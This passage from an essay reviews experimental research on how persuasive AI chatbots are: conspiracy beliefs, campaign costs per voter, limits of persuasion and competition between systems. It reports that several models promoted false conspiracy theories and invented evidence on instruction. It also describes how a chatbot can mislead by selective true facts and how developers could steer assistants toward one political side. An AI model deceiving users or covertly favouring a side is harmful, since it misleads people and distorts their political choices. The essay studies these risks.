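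The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. The chatbot raised belief in the theories by 13.6 points when it argued for them and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against them, and the difference in size could easily be chance. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false, so ideal judges would have become more doubtful on average in both cases. Instead, people moved towards whichever side the chatbot argued. The standard GPT-4o gave similar results because it promoted the theories just as readily.

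The chatbot's arguments seemed stronger and more novel to people who heard the case for a theory than to people who heard the case against it. Trust in AI also rose more among those who heard the case for the theory, even though the chatbot had misled them.

Truth had an advantage in some respects. Very large shifts were more often towards disbelief, with 16% of people moving by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory and 7% when it argued for it. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, its effect when promoting the theories fell by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, while its effect when debunking them hardly changed. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts.

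The remaining 4.6 points show how a persuader can mislead people without lying. A chatbot can mention that a government once ran a secret programme but leave out that the programme had nothing to do with the theory. A fact-checker would find nothing false. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model would ask why the prosecutor mentioned the programme, but most people talking to a chatbot don't ask.

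The participants in these results chose theories they were unsure about, with an average starting belief of 55. Someone who thinks the moon landing was obviously real would presumably be harder to persuade, but the experiment didn't measure how much harder. On the evidence so far, rational belief only weakly limits how far undecided people can be persuaded, and whoever writes the chatbot's instructions can raise or lower that limit.

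### Getting people to listen

Researchers paid the participants in all these experiments. Real campaigns have to interrupt people who are doing something else, and they have had much less success at persuading them.

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) reviewed 40 field experiments on canvassing, calls, mailings and advertising. The average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They then ran nine experiments of their own, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, and the average was again zero. Some contact worked months before an election, but Mother Jones reports that the effect had worn off by election day. In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck also found, in 59 experiments, that political advertising had small effects regardless of the context, message,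 sender or receiver.

In paid text chats, professional canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, and AI systems moved them by almost twice as much. If canvassers' effect on real votes is close to zero, doubling it would still leave it close to zero. This is probably the best argument against AI having a decisive advantage, though it applies most directly to contests between parties, where voters can learn most of what they want to know from a candidate's party. But canvassers have durably changed attitudes on single issues, including prejudice against transgender people, through long conversations at the door.

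Kalla and Broockman's own work also includes an exception. Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran experiments early in the campaign to find out which groups of voters its conversations moved. In *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), they report that those groups stayed persuadable until election day. In one state, choosing whom to visit on this basis produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing by polls, experience and intuition. The gain came from testing and learning, which machines can do on a larger scale, but they would still have to wait for real voters' answers, as Working America did.

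### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the cost of getting people's attention in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They first compared chatbots with material made by people in two experiments on more than 10,000 participants. In the first, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. In the second, a newer Claude model did no better than real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds.

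The tie may partly reflect the researchers' instructions to the chatbots, which were to listen, show compassion and build rapport. The chatbots wrote only about 260 to 280 words per conversation, less than the slowed AI wrote in the 2026 experiments, when it lost its lead over coached debaters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven newer models and found that they did beat campaign adverts.

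Chen and colleagues then tried to recruit people in three ways and worked out what it would cost to gain one supporter, assuming that each conversation had the lasting 5-point effect from the experiment:

| How people came to the message | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advert on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same kind of advert, with a payment of $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
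| Paid survey site | $2.39 | $48 |
| Video advert on YouTube, no chatbot | $0.05 | $100 |

Simon quotes a range of $48 to $75 from the published version. Either way, the chatbots look cheaper, but the researchers assumed that a video shown to real viewers keeps only 1% of the effect it has on paid participants, while a chatbot keeps all of it. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. The median was 14%, which would lower the video's cost to about $7 per voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14%, its cost would rise to between $340 and $530.

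At these prices, the chatbot is cheaper only if the video loses about 98% of its effect and the chatbot loses none. The first condition could hold, since Hewitt and colleagues also divide survey effects by about 100 to estimate the effects of adverts in real campaigns. The second is doubtful. People who choose to chat are at least paying attention, but Chen and colleagues noticed in the transcripts that people who came through Meta were less willing to engage than the paid participants.

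Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert that offered $1, 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two. This result has been widely repeated, and in Huxiu's version only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to chat with an AI about politics. Most of those who didn't reply had probably scrolled past without considering the offer. Few people respond to any online advert, and the researchers did not test one that offered a chat with a human, so the low response shows that attention is scarce but not that people avoid AI.

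For a campaign that has to buy attention, the chatbot's greater effect on each person who chats roughly makes up for the low response. If 0.9% of viewers chat and each chat has a 5-point effect, the campaign gains about 4.4 votes for every 10,000 people who see the advert. Under the researchers' assumptions, the video gains 5.

Limited attention constrains a campaign's chatbot much more than it constrains the developer of an assistant that people open every day. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, and some of them bring up politics themselves.

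### When the target has something to lose

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that persuasion is very different from chess. A faster chess player can look further ahead and win, but few problems outside games reward speed in that way. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than people with AI tools of their own at forecasting events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit of what anyone can achieve at those tasks. Persuading someone to act against their own interests is also different from changing their opinion in a survey, which has no consequences for them.

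*AI is not normal technology*, a forum reply, says the predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be, and uses the history of chess to show how the argument may hold up over time. For some years after computers beat the world champion, a person working with a program could still beat a program alone. Then the programs improved until the person added nothing.

In the 2026 experiments, AI systems clearly beat skilled human persuaders, which counts against the idea that such people are near the limit of persuasion. But the experiments don't settle the dispute. The human persuaders had no AI help during their conversations, so nobody tested the teams of people and AI that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. The most any target could lose was a £1 bonus, which went to a children's charity, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves describe the stakes as low.

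In the quiz study by Schoenegger, Liu and colleagues, people earned money for right answers, so being misled cost them a little money. Claude still led them to wrong answers more often than paid human persuaders did, but the people it misled didn't know they were losing money. It is harder to get people to do something they know will hurt them than to deceive them about what will hurt them, though deception alone can cost people their savings, as ordinary fraud shows. The limit that Narayanan and Kapoor describe probably holds best where people can see what they stand to lose.

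Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people who would publicly support it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude, Grok or Gemini argued for it, that share rose by only 4 to 9 percentage points, and none of the increases was clearly different from zero, even though all three models had raised private belief by at least 16 points. The researchers suggest that people worry that spreading something false will hurt their reputation. The posts were hypothetical, but even an imagined audience seems to have made people more careful.

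### When both sides have a machine

Voters in a real campaign hear from more than one side. If opposing effects subtract from each other, a voter who talks to equally persuasive systems from both campaigns ends up with the view she started with, and making both systems faster doesn't change that. If one campaign has such a system and the other relies on people, the campaign with the system would be about 5 or 6 points ahead, based on the 2026 figures.

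None of the experiments described here had two persuaders compete for the same target. Costello and colleagues came closest. After their chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory, they told people that it had misled them, and a second chatbot corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory then fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below its level before the first conversation. In a later experiment, the effect of a debunking conversation persisted after corrections.

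That is encouraging, because it suggests an opponent can undo false persuasion more easily than true persuasion. But the correction had advantages a rival campaign would lack. It came at once, from the researchers, with an announcement that the first chatbot had deceived people. A rival has to find the same voter, doesn't know what she heard, and has an obvious motive for calling the other side dishonest.

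Competition may also help explain Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero effect. By the last weeks of an American election, voters have heard so much from both parties that one more conversation adds little. This would limit any persuader in a heavily contested campaign, but it wouldn't protect people on a subject where only one side speaks, or in a private chat that no opponent knows about.

### Would a slight advantage be enough?

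People who think AI persuasion is dangerous can accept most of this and reply that a machine doesn't need to overwhelm everyone. A persuader only somewhat better than people might still prevail if it talks to the same person often, chooses its targets well, or faces no equally persuasive opponent.

The AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, so a single conversation has little lasting effect. The lasting effect of repeated conversations depends on how their effects combine. Suppose each conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the accumulated effect survives each month, roughly the share that remained after a month in the 2025 study. The effect of monthly conversations would then level off at 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. Suppose instead that each conversation adds a permanent 1.9 points. After a year of monthly conversations, the total would be about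 23 points and still rising. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as an open question, so there is no evidence for either assumption.

Persuading one minister could matter more than persuading 10,000 voters, but there is no experimental evidence on people like that. The nearest result is that the AI's lead over human persuaders was only a little smaller among targets who knew more about the issue (5.4 points at the 75th percentile of knowledge, compared with 7.0 at the 25th). Expertise may therefore offer only limited protection. But ministers also have advisers, opponents and reasons to be suspicious, and there are too few of them for a machine to test many messages on, so its speed helps least with these targets.

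Some evidence suggests that susceptibility to AI persuasion varies by degree across people and is not confined to a small minority. Costello and colleagues used a statistical method that searches many personal characteristics at once for those that predict a larger change of belief. They estimated the gap in final belief between people whom a chatbot argued into a theory and similar people whom it argued out of it. The gap was 39 points in the most movable quarter of participants and still a sizable 17.5 points in the least movable quarter. Age, race and political identity did not reliably predict who would move.

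In a close election, a small shift in votes would be enough to change the result. If one voter in a hundred switches from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by two points. The campaign still has to find those voters and get them to talk, as Working America did in its early experiments, and the other campaign can look for them too.

**Long relationships.** Nobody has tested persuasion by a chatbot that someone has used for a year. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them and form one-sided attachments to them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a message from a friend can be unusually effective, and that their human persuaders were all strangers. The indirect evidence on chatbots points both ways. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, by 5.4 points for each standard deviation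 of trust, and talking to the chatbot raised their trust a little further, so trust and persuasion could reinforce each other. But frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, by 4.2 points per standard deviation of use, perhaps because they had seen it make mistakes. These correlations don't show how a long relationship would affect any one person.

Competition cancels out the advantage of the best system only if that system will argue for both sides. Costello and colleagues told four leading models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 nearly always complied. GPT-5.2 complied in only 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the others, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

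Few people would object to that particular refusal, but it shows that a model's training can determine which side gets its help, whatever the user asks for. Political differences may also arise without a deliberate choice. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks*, the models were substantially more persuasive when arguing for the Democratic position than for the Republican one. The study covered only two issues, so the Democratic positions may just have been easier to defend.

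Of the five routes, control over which side an AI favours has the most direct evidence and depends least on speed. A developer whose assistant already has people's attention could favour one side in millions of conversations without writing any faster than its competitors. Rivals could offset this only if they had comparable systems and audiences, and if voters used more than one assistant.
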